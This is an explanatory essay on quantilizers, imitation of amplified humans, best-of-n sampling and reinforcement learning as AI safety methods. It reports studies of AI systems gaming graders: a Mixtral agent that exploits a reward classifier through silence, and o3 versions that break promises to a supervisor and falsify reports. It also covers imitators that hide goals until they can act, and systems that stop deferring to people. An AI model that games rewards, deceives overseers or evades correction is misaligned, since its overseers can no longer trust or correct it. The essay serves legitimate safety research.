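Hubinger and colleagues also consider describing a world in which AI progress has stopped, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This makes future AI authors less likely, but it can't rule out an AI that already exists. Splitting the work into smaller requests also helps only partly. If each request asks for a modest amount of research, a human remains a plausible author. But if operators then feed the results into the next request, as HCH would, the model's input shows years of research appearing overnight, which again suggests an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues think this rules out most ways of dividing up thinking among predictions of this kind.

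The most modest suggestion is for an operator to try increasingly ambitious requests and stop as soon as the outputs no longer improve. This avoids conditioning on ability that the model can't deliver, which would add risk for no benefit. It fits well with mild quantilizing, but it no longer guarantees a human author. If AI wrote a quarter of the training texts, a request with no quality requirement would return AI-style text about a quarter of the time. To get a reliably human base distribution, operators would probably have to collect new work from people they can identify and see which tools those people use.

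## Learning to imitate the amplified human

Nobody can collect plans from someone who has thought for a thousand years, or answers from an endless tree of consultants. Existing human work shows only what people can do today, so a model has to imitate the amplified human. The quantilizer then selects from the model's distribution instead of from A, so evidence that A is safe helps only to the extent that the model matches A.

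### No examples to learn from

Training a model to imitate is inexpensive when examples already exist. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can reproduce most or all of a strong model's performance by training another model on its outputs, for much less than the original training cost.

The three forms of amplification differ in how many examples they can supply. Developers can record people working with AI assistants, and they can record HCH one level at a time, because a person consulting the current model is a team that actually exists. But no recording of Bob, the trusted man with a million years to think, could cover more than an ordinary lifetime. Developers would have to train a model on Bob's ordinary days and let it continue from there. After 200 years Bob would be using ideas that appear nowhere in his records, so the model would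 have to reproduce how he learns as well as what he knows.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that imitation can do this. A person's brain keeps changing over months of study, but a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once training ends. In the discussion of his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it several textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, and the model has only a limited number of processing steps before it must produce its next word. Byrnes thinks the model's notes to itself wouldn't help, because it wouldn't understand them any better than the textbooks.

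Another participant replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, each giving its later processing a better starting point. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes also cited reports that language models weren't inventing useful new concepts in mathematics. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, described earlier, makes this argument less persuasive, because Claude suggested the step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians most. But models like Claude also learn by reinforcement, in which developers reward good results, so the proof is weak evidence about what pure imitation can achieve.

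Reinforcement learning would let the model of Bob keep improving, but it would weaken the case for trusting the model. One critic imagined a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, then learns to raise its score and soon stops being kind. Similarly, if the model of Bob learns by any rule other than imitating Bob, his good character is no longer much evidence about what the model will become.

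The critic was responding to Cole Wyeth, who wants a model that learns only as the human would. In the discussion of Wyeth's *Alignment proposal*, Wyeth concedes that nobody can fully carry out the plan yet, because imitators don't cope well enough with unfamiliar situations.

### Predictions that leave nothing to select

Even for an ordinary person, it is unclear where a quantilizer's range of options would come from. A reader raised this problem in the discussion of issue 48 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research. A very good predictor would put nearly all its probability on what the person will actually do. A poor one would spread its probability over other actions too, but that spread would reflect the predictor's flaws, not the person's behavior.

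Suppose a shop manager always responds to complaints by phoning the unhappy customers. An excellent predictor gives this plan a probability of 99.9% and all other plans combined 0.1%. Even if every alternative scores higher than phoning, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 will still phone customers 99% of the time. A weaker predictor might give phoning 60% and spread the other 40% over plans it can't rule out. If at least a quarter of that 40% scores higher than phoning, the same quantilizer will never phone anyone. It will choose only plans that this manager would never have chosen, so the manager's good record is no evidence that they are safe.

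The variety in the earlier shop example came from describing managers in general. Operators could preserve it by not telling the predictor which manager to imitate. This doesn't work for Bob, because the proposal is to imitate one carefully chosen person.

Shah admitted to having no great answer. He thought that people often fail to choose a plan because they didn't happen to think of it, not because they considered it and judged it bad. He therefore suggested varying the person's starting conditions and predicting what they would do in each case. The predictor could reorder a list of options, make the room slightly warmer, or suppose that the person had just thought of some random words. If P(s) is the probability of starting condition s, the base distribution becomes

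B(a) = sum over s of P(s) × (probability that the person takes action a, given s).

The person can act differently in different conditions, even if the predictor is certain what they would do in each one. The variety in actions then comes from the person rather than from the predictor's uncertainty.

Shah pointed out that this can make decisions worse. Changing the temperature, for example, is a bad way to vary a decision about whether to wear a jacket. The choice of conditions also affects the catastrophe rate. If one random word in a thousand would prompt the manager to delete the complaints form, deletion has a probability of 0.1% in the base distribution, however rarely the manager would delete the form in ordinary work.

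Another participant suggested weighting actions by how little they would change the agent's ability to pursue other goals. This weighting needs no detailed model of a person, but it doesn't draw on the human track record.

Amplification should make real variety in Bob's plans easier to find. Over a thousand years, a different word on the first morning might lead Bob to a very different plan. But the model's predictions about Bob's year 900 will also be much less reliable than those about his next day. If it produces ten different plans, operators can't easily tell whether Bob might have written any of them or whether the differences only reflect the model's uncertainty.

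### How selection enlarges small errors

Write M(a) for the probability that the model gives to action a. A quantilizer that uses the model as its base satisfies

Q(a) ≤ M(a) / q.

When a quantilizer's base distribution is a learned model of a person, its behavior is limited relative to the model, not the person. If the model gives a probability of 0.0001 to a disastrous plan that the person would never produce, quantilizing at q = 0.01 can raise that probability to 0.01, and quantilizing at q = 0.0001 can raise it to 1.

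More generally, if the model's catastrophe rate exceeds the amplified human's rate c' by δ, the cap is (c' + δ)/q. The table assumes that c' is one in ten million.

| Extra probability of disaster (δ) | Cap at q = 1 | Cap at q = 0.1 | Cap at q = 0.01 | Cap at q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 909,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 91 |
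| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | No protection |

An error of one in 10,000 raises the cap about a thousandfold at q = 0.1, even though the model would look almost perfect in ordinary use.

Standard training does little to remove such errors. Developers usually penalize a model by −ln of the probability it gave to what the person did. If the model shifts a share δ of its probability to actions the person never takes, the average penalty rises by only −ln(1 − δ), or about 0.0001 when δ is 0.0001. But giving zero probability to an action the person takes even once would incur an infinite penalty, so training favors a model that rules out very little.

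### Exact and inexact copies

In the written exchange with Christiano quoted earlier, Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, and he considered this an advantage over rewarding results. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that it does so, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would add nothing that the programmer wouldn't have added.

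The kind of error in an inexact copy determines how much of this advantage it keeps. Yudkowsky thought a copy of Christiano would be fairly safe if its only difference were an IQ five points lower. But if all we know is that a human judge can't tell the copy from the original, the copy could still do any harm the judge can't detect.

Yudkowsky also argued that exact imitation takes more ability than the person being imitated has. It is harder to imitate the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar than to beat him at Go. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concluded that a perfect imitator of humans would have to be superintelligent, so developers would need to control a dangerous AI before they could build the safe one. They could settle for a less capable imitator but would lose the guarantee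 that exactness provided.

Finding the errors by testing could be very slow. Yudkowsky described a scheme that trains many predictors, compares them with real human answers and discards the unfaithful ones. If one predictor shifts a millionth of its probability to corrupted messages, each honest answer lowers the odds that it is the faithful one by only a millionth, so reducing those odds a thousandfold takes about seven million answers. At one day of human work per answer, that is about 19,000 years. Christiano thought a better method would need only a few samples per bad predictor, though he had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors.

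Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He was willing to accept copies that "mess up all over the place", as long as they didn't search for ways to achieve the wrong thing. He proposed two safeguards:

- **Informed oversight.** A more capable overseer checks the model's actions with access to its internal workings. With the Rubik's Cube program, the overseer could look for the reason the model wrote each part and might find the hidden phone signals that way.
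- **Worst-case training.** Developers look for situations in which the model would behave disastrously and train it not to. Alternatively, they try to prove that no such situations exist, or understand the model well enough to see why it would behave safely.

Christiano considered both problems hard, and said he would largely lose hope in his approach if either proved impossible. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) gives some reason for concern about worst-case training, because developers can't search every possible input and training against known attacks had failed to prevent many real failures of other kinds. The paper proposes attacking the model's internal representations during training instead of only its inputs. An amplified human would presumably meet many situations that developers hadn't thought to test.

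### Amplifying Bob or amplifying his imitation

Hubinger would trust the real Bob with more time but not a model that merely behaves like him. Two models could match Bob's behavior on every recorded day even if one reasons from values like Bob's and the other has a different goal that happened to produce Bob-like behavior during training. Nobody could tell them apart from the records, but after 500 years of thinking they might produce completely different plans. Hubinger expected that ordinary imitation would probably produce a model with the wrong goal, and thought it might be unsafe even to train one.

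Hubinger wanted a model that tries to work out what the real Bob would do if amplified, and then does that. An agent with this aim could still be dangerous, because it might seize computers to predict Bob better. To avoid this, he defined the goal in terms of the model's own outputs instead of the state of the world.

Yudkowsky asked why this would stop an agent from seeking more computing power. Hubinger cited a proof by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner that the usual incentives to gain power disappear when a goal concerns only sequences of actions and observations. Hubinger acknowledged that other problems remained, and that developers could describe a safe kind of model without knowing how to train one.

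Yudkowsky's objection to copying Bob doesn't require a hidden goal, since he thought even random errors would be dangerous at a large enough scale.

### When staying close to an imitator is not enough

Developers of language models already try to keep optimization close to an imitator. They start with a base model that predicts text, then train it to earn rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from the base model. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(a)/M(a)) over the actions the trained agent takes, where π(a) and M(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the base model assign to action a. A quantilizer's density ratio is at most 1/q, so its KL divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 nats at q = 0.01.

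In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell show why a limit on KL divergence from the base may fail when the base is only an imitation of a trusted person. If the imitator gives a 1% chance to an action the person never takes, an agent that matches the imitator perfectly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes that action.

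Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. Suppose it has watched Bob for 20,000 days. One hypothesis is that he will carry on as before. Another is that he will carry on as before until his 200th birthday, then do whatever earns the highest score. Both fit the records equally well, so the predictor favors the steady Bob over the switching Bob only because the steady Bob takes fewer bits to describe. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, its relative weight is about

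2^(−Δ).

At 20 bits, this is about one in a million. A quantilizer with q slightly below one in a million could behave like the switching Bob every time from his 200th birthday onward, no matter how decent the real Bob is.

More ordinary data does little to fix this, because every normal day fits both hypotheses. It only rules out simple events that could have triggered a switch. The four researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

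Amplification makes the problem worse because by design it puts Bob in situations that nobody has recorded, many of which, such as his 200th birthday, are very easy to describe.

Cohen and his co-authors tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student. The agent earned a reward when another program classified the student's replies as positive. The researchers gave it a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

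The agent learned to say nothing, because mutual silence was a dependable way to score. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget to establish the silence, and continuing it then took very little. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. A language model that compared transcripts rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the agent's 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

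A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent had stayed close to the base model but moved far from the people the model imitated. Their estimate is a guess, and broken transcripts on the web may contain more blank turns than real conversations do.

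The experiment also didn't test every step of the theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal predictor, and the theorem would require the high reward to be what made the silence simple, but the silence was simple for other reasons. The experiment does show an optimizer finding a simple behavior that the base model rarely produces and repeating it with little penalty for departing from the base model.

One participant in an online discussion argued that a system that can predict rewards in a new situation can probably also predict normal behavior there. Another disagreed, because people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it came from steps they would never have taken. A third suggested checking whether an output looks normal at several scales, from individual words to a summary of the whole. A summary of the silent lesson would look odd even if each blank reply were fairly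 likely after the one before it, but so might a summary of a truly original plan.

### An imitator that asks for help

The same paper proposes using a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the chance that a manager deletes the complaints form is 1% under one hypothesis, 0.01% under another and zero under a third, the imitator uses zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

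If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. So if M(a) is the pessimistic probability and H(a) the person's own,

Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ H(a)/q.

This restores the original guarantee relative to the real person, as long as the quantilizer also asks for help when less than q of the probability remains.

The imitator asks less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues proved that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time steps. The requests may never stop, though. If the probability were 1/√t at step t, the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

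That is manageable if the person is available to answer, like someone who works with an AI assistant or who consults the current model in one round of HCH training. But nobody can ask Bob what he would do after a thousand years. His imitator would probably need help constantly, since plausible hypotheses about him would disagree about almost everything by then.

The exact method also takes too much computation, and nobody yet knows a practical approximation that keeps its guarantee. The 2024 paper suggests that a group of models might help, but expresses hesitation about recommending this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis.

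*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related but more practical method. Its algorithm combines several models and either produces an output or abstains. The algorithm's risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which ones those are. But the safe models have to overlap in what they produce, and several models of an amplified human might rarely agree on an original solution.

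Developers can also make the proxy score more pessimistic by penalizing atypical outputs, as *From Curiosity to Caution* does. This could lower the ranking of strange, disastrous plans, but it would also lower the ranking of brilliant plans that look strange.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers who warned about optimizing against an imitator, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that imitation itself is unlikely to cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and a capable learner trained to imitate people should avoid such an obvious mistake.

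They also respond to six arguments that imitators are dangerous. One is that perfectly efficient planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, so a learner might adopt it by mistake. They reply that no human has ever planned that efficiently, and that a learner's model has to fit all its data. A model in which people plan like humans in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few would be needlessly complicated.

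Another argument is that an imitator has to contain a planner to predict people who plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan in a computer's memory does nothing unless something carries it out.

Cohen and Hutter's longest reply concerns an agent inside the model that has its own goal, imitates people during training and waits for a chance to act. Hubinger feared something similar in an imitation of Bob. They argue that the agent's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part of the model that predicts humans. A rock could do that equally well, so further training would tend to degrade the agent or replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the model's design.

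They also doubt the agent would realize that its choices could affect the outside world after training. This seems less convincing for language models, which learn from text that describes how developers train and use such models.

In a separate discussion, one participant argued that current language models seem to solve problems by imitating human problem-solvers. The dangerous kind of imitator would solve problems of its own in order to imitate people, which models do not yet seem to do. The participant took each stronger model that still works the current way as weak evidence that the dangerous kind will come later. A critic expected it to arrive once models could predict people by reasoning about why human brains developed as they did. A predictor that reasons like an agent might then be simpler than one that contains a complete description of a brain.

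The case for safe imitation is compatible with the theorem about optimization. A one-in-a-million chance that Bob suddenly becomes a perfect optimizer hardly matters to someone who takes a single draw from the imitator, but it matters a great deal to someone who selects the best one-in-a-million output. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore supports drawing from an imitator with no selection or very mild selection much more than it supports hard quantilizing.

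A critic on an online forum also objected that nobody knows what people would do if they suddenly gained total power, and that some might well choose to rule everyone else. Another participant replied that there would probably be many imitators, that none would gain such power overnight, and that very few people would want humanity to go extinct. This reply is fairly reassuring about models that imitate ordinary people at ordinary speed, but less so about an imitation of Bob after a million years of thought, because the people in the historical record never had the chance to take over the world.

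## Building the distribution by repeated selection

Developers can also make rare solutions common without finding a better human. They can draw many outputs from a model of ordinary humans, keep the best, train a new model on those, and repeat. Good outputs become more common with each round, and the final model serves as the amplified distribution A. Developers already improve language models in roughly this way, so plenty of data is available for this method, unlike for one that gives Bob a million years.

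### The top tenth of the top tenth

Suppose the score never changes and each model imitates perfectly. A developer keeps the top tenth of the human distribution, trains a model to reproduce it, and keeps the top tenth of that model's outputs. What remains is the top hundredth of the original distribution. After n rounds the surviving fraction is q^n, so the density ratio relative to ordinary humans can reach

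1/q^n.

Five rounds at q = 0.1 can therefore multiply an outcome's probability by up to 100,000. On the hard task, if solutions and catastrophes both rank at the top, the solution rate rises from one in a million to one in ten, and the catastrophe rate rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred. A sixth round raises the cap on the catastrophe rate to 10%, the same as for a quantilizer that selects from ordinary humans in a single step.

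Repeated selection with retraining, like a prompt that asks for an exceptional person, greatly reduces the work of strict selection. Selecting one output in 100,000 directly takes about 100,000 drafts for every output kept. Five rounds that each keep one draft in ten take about 50 drafts for every output kept, plus the training.

### Letting the systems choose what comes next

In 2020 Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, described a more ambitious version in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. It selects among question-answering systems, meaning programs that can answer any question, including what a good question-answering system would be like. The scheme has four steps:

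1. People provide a base distribution of such systems and a score for judging them, and a quantilizer selects from that base.
2. Developers train a model to generate systems like the selected ones (distillation).
3. They draw two systems from this model, ask one for a safe distribution to select from next and the other for a better score, and quantilize again.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until another round changes nothing, then put the original problem to the result.

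Because the two systems are independent draws, no system grades itself.

Demski wanted the score to change because he didn't expect anyone to write a score, or even a fixed rule for interpreting human feedback, that would be safe to optimize. The first score might only add up explicit ratings. A later one might also account for reviewers' written comments or for ratings given by mistake. People would keep some control through the first round. If they saw a system do something stupid, they could add that to the feedback and start again, which would immediately eliminate systems that behaved that way.

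Iterated amplification instead puts a person in every round, which probably makes it safer but limits it to what people can achieve by dividing up problems. In Demski's scheme, the systems can improve the method of reasoning itself. If the rounds started too early, after very little human feedback, he expected them to produce nonsense. With a moderate amount of feedback, the systems might get on the right track, but he saw a high risk that they would become very capable and malign. After several rounds, they might also stop listening to people on important matters because they had concluded that people must be mistaken.

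### How the guarantee wears away

By the end of the post, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. If the base distribution has a catastrophe probability of c, one round of sampling from its top fraction q has a catastrophe probability of at most c/q. If each round's output becomes the next round's base, the bound after n rounds is c/q^n. With c at one in ten million and q at 0.1, the bound reaches 100% after seven rounds.

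Demski suggested that the risks of all the rounds might add up to very little if each round produced systems that were much better at recognizing catastrophes and could therefore propose much safer bases. This requires each round to cut the catastrophe rate by a larger factor than selection raises it. At q = 0.1, selection can raise the rate tenfold, so the selected systems have to propose bases with less than a tenth of the systems' own worst-case catastrophe rate.

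The arithmetic is more favorable than it looks, because the quantilizer's guarantee holds for any score, even a malicious one. Let b(n) be the probability that a system selected in round n is catastrophic, and c(n) the catastrophe rate of the base in that round if a sound system proposed it. A catastrophic system might propose anything. A sound one adds at most c(n)/q, so

b(n) ≤ b(n−1) + c(n)/q.

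The table compares three cases, all with q = 0.1 and a first base at one in ten million.

| Rounds | Each output is the next base | Sound systems propose bases as safe as the first | Each base is twice as safe as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 571,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 516,000 |
| 7 | No protection | 1 in 143,000 | 1 in 504,000 |
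| 100 | No protection | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

In the last column the total never exceeds one in 500,000, no matter how many rounds there are.

However, "catastrophic" now has to include every system that would propose an unsafe base, or that would approve a system that would do so later. A slightly careless system may do no harm itself but still start a chain that leads to an unsafe base. Such systems are presumably far more common than openly disastrous ones, so one in ten million is probably much too optimistic a starting point. Demski also admitted that it wasn't clear how to argue that better scores and bases would reduce the risk enough.

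### Random choices and drifting values

An ordinary quantilizer relies on random choices usually being harmless. Demski thought this was much less likely when the choice is among systems that will design other systems. A randomly chosen bad score can lead to a bad system, which supplies a bad base for the next round, and nothing in the scheme automatically corrects this. The scheme recovers only if every proposed base still contains some good systems and every score is sound enough to identify them by.

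Demski also argued that the first base distribution might be unusable. The quantilizer has to find a system that fits the human feedback closely, and very few random systems do, so q must be tiny. But there should be many other value systems just as coherent as ours, and a random system could have any of them. The catastrophe rate c could therefore be larger than q, which would put c/q above 100% and leave the quantilizer with no meaningful guarantee even in the first round.

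Demski suggested two repairs in the comments. One was to draw only from systems close to the current one, which would require only that small changes to a sound system are rarely catastrophic. Suppose one such change in a billion is catastrophic, and each round keeps the better half of the candidates. Each round then adds at most two in a billion to the probability of catastrophe, so 1,000 rounds add at most about one in 500,000.

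"Close" is hard to define. Changing a few of a neural network's internal numbers might reverse its values, so Demski preferred to compare systems by their answers. But a single changed answer can also lead to reversed values, because a system might keep its own values and still propose a score that favors reversing them. One could also compare the answers of the systems each system would produce, and of the systems those would produce, but each extra generation makes it much harder to draw candidates.

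Demski's other repair was to require every new system to be better than the last, perhaps on several measures, and to stop when no safe improvement was available. One measure would be the chance of catastrophe, which each system might have to halve. This limits drift, but earlier systems would estimate that chance, and he noted that a single bad estimate could itself become a catastrophe. The process is also quite likely to stop early. If only one nearby system in a thousand is an improvement, q has to be 0.001 or less, and selecting that hard may not be safe.

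A participant in the discussion compared repeated selection to evolution. An organism can't change itself much in one generation, but over many generations little limits where a species ends up.

### Is slightly above human level safe?

Rohin Shah covered the post in his newsletter and thought Demski was asking for more than necessary. Shah wrote that if an AI system had learned a decent notion of being helpful, "we're probably fine". Demski answered that people at MIRI tend to take that phrase as a strong sign that things are not fine. He wanted an actual probability instead, because nobody can build reliable knowledge out of many arguments that each end in "probably".

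Shah found this attitude reasonable for an arbitrarily powerful AI, but basically wrong for one whose optimization is "not ridiculously far above" a human's. Demski would have agreed only about optimization at or below human level. Society disproportionately rewards whoever is slightly better than everyone else, so a system that wrote a little better than any human author could gain enormous influence. If its values were somewhat wrong, it could gradually change what people care about or steer AI safety research in a bad direction.

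Shah replied that powerful people with terrible values have not ended humanity so far, and that Demski's story started after the designers had already failed. He said designers can inspect a system's reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to examine later ones. He expected any bad optimization that got past these checks to have little effect. Demski said that those powerful people had not grown up inside an AI laboratory, and that designers might misjudge how capable their system was. He gave the example of GPT-3, which could imitate many different people and so probably had more knowledge than its answers showed.

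Shah's position seems stronger where each round is small and people look closely at the results before starting the next. He preferred methods that let people notice and fix failures over a single method that would work at any level of ability. But this preference assumes that the failures will be visible in testing.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, has a density ratio of at most n because it can return an output only after drawing it in one of n tries. It is slightly less efficient than quantilizing. If a perfect score picks out any solution that appears, the probability of success is

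1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is one in a million, a million draws succeed about 63% of the time, whereas a quantilizer at q = 0.000001 always succeeds with the same maximum density ratio. Reaching 95% takes about three million draws, which also triples the upper bound on catastrophe risk. On average, though, best-of-n stays closer to its base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an upper limit of ln(n) − (n − 1)/n on its KL divergence from the base. At n = 10 this is 1.4 nats, compared with up to 2.3 for the matching quantilizer.

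*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how much repeated sampling helps. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Across several tasks and models, the share of problems solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold.

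If each problem had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The 44% that remained unsolved must have had far lower chances. For example, a problem with a one in 1,000 chance per attempt has only about a 22% chance of being solved in 250 attempts. More sampling does little for such problems, which are the ones an amplified base is supposed to help with.

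These figures also depend on being able to tell which attempt succeeded. For software, tests can do this. *Large Language Monkeys* found that without such a check, selecting answers by majority vote or learned scores stopped improving results after several hundred samples.

Harder selection can also make results worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots, using imperfect scores for safety and task completion. In one test, always taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidates led to safe completion 48.7% of the time and safety violations 7.8% of the time. Choosing at random with a preference for higher scores raised safe completion to 53.0% and lowered violations to 5.2%. This roughly fits the argument for quantilizing, but the gain was modest and no single setting was best under every kind of error.

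An operator could in principle use the condition in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to calculate the n at which best-of-n starts to do harm, but this requires knowing the true quality of outputs at every level of the score. An operator who knew that would have little need for the score.

### Training on what scored well

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so the next task starts from the same base distribution, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. When developers use it for mathematics and programming, the model typically attempts each problem several times, a program grades the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The improved model then makes the next attempts.

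If training continued until the model produced only correct answers, in the same proportions as before, the density ratio for each would be 1/p, the same as quantilizing at q = p. But training changes the proportions by favoring correct answers that were already likely, because the model produces them more often. Developers also frequently leave out the penalty for moving away from the original model, and without it no limit like 1/q applies. As Wahi notes, training can make extremely unlikely behavior easy to reach and reusable on every later input.

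Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether this process discovers solutions or only makes existing ones common. That year, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues, compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

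Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems in a grade-school math set. The original model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. They concluded that the trained models' solutions were already in the original distribution, but found that distillation from a stronger teacher could add new ones. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) likewise describe reinforcement learning as amplifying behavior that models learned from their original training text.

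Newer measurements often show the same crossover. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the 2025 project ProRL argued that much longer training lets a model solve some problems that the original couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. In *KARL* (2026), models trained to search for information over many steps improved at every number of attempts, including on questions they had never answered before. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning narrowed a model that had already studied worked solutions to the same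 questions, but improved success within 32 attempts when applied directly to an earlier version that hadn't studied them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. A problem that the model solves even once in eight attempts is almost certain to fall within 256, so further training on it can't add to the number of problems within reach. But training continues anyway, and it concentrates the model on a few favorite approaches, at the cost of others that would have solved different problems. These are averages over their two tests of intermediate difficulty:

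| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 80% |
| 5 passes through the data | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 passes through the data | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 passes barely improved the success rate on single attempts and lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by nearly five points. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number that the original could. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the share solved within 256 above the original model's on the harder tests.

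However, 256 failures don't prove that a solution was absent. A solution with a rate of one in 1,000 has a 77% chance of never appearing in 256 attempts, and language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text. It is therefore hard to distinguish new solutions from very rare ones by sampling. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that with enough attempts a model can reach some correct answers by accident, which makes the original model look better than it is.

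Most of these experiments used fairly small models. The Riemann proof came from a far larger effort, using a model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so it would be surprising if this training could only bring out what a model already did fairly often. Testing whether Claude before this training would ever have suggested the key step might take more samples than anyone could draw.

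If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions common, it can't give a quantilizer a cure that the base distribution never contains. If it reaches solutions that were practically absent from the base distribution, the density ratio is enormous, and the base distribution's safety record provides almost no evidence about whether the result is safe.

### What else becomes common

Training also makes anything else that scores well more common. The clearest evidence for this comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studies reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that tries to please its grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what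 its developers intend.

One experiment used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Two copies of each version were trained on different sets of fictional documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise.

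| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The grader's influence on harmless choices of programming style also grew over the run, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

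The column for a grader that rewards honesty is the most worrying for anyone who selects by test results, because the late version broke its promise less often there than the early one. Shah's argument depends on designers noticing failures before they matter, but designers who ran only that test would have thought training had made the model more honest.

The study covers one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fictional documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests, and the size of the effect varied greatly between them. On one style choice, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

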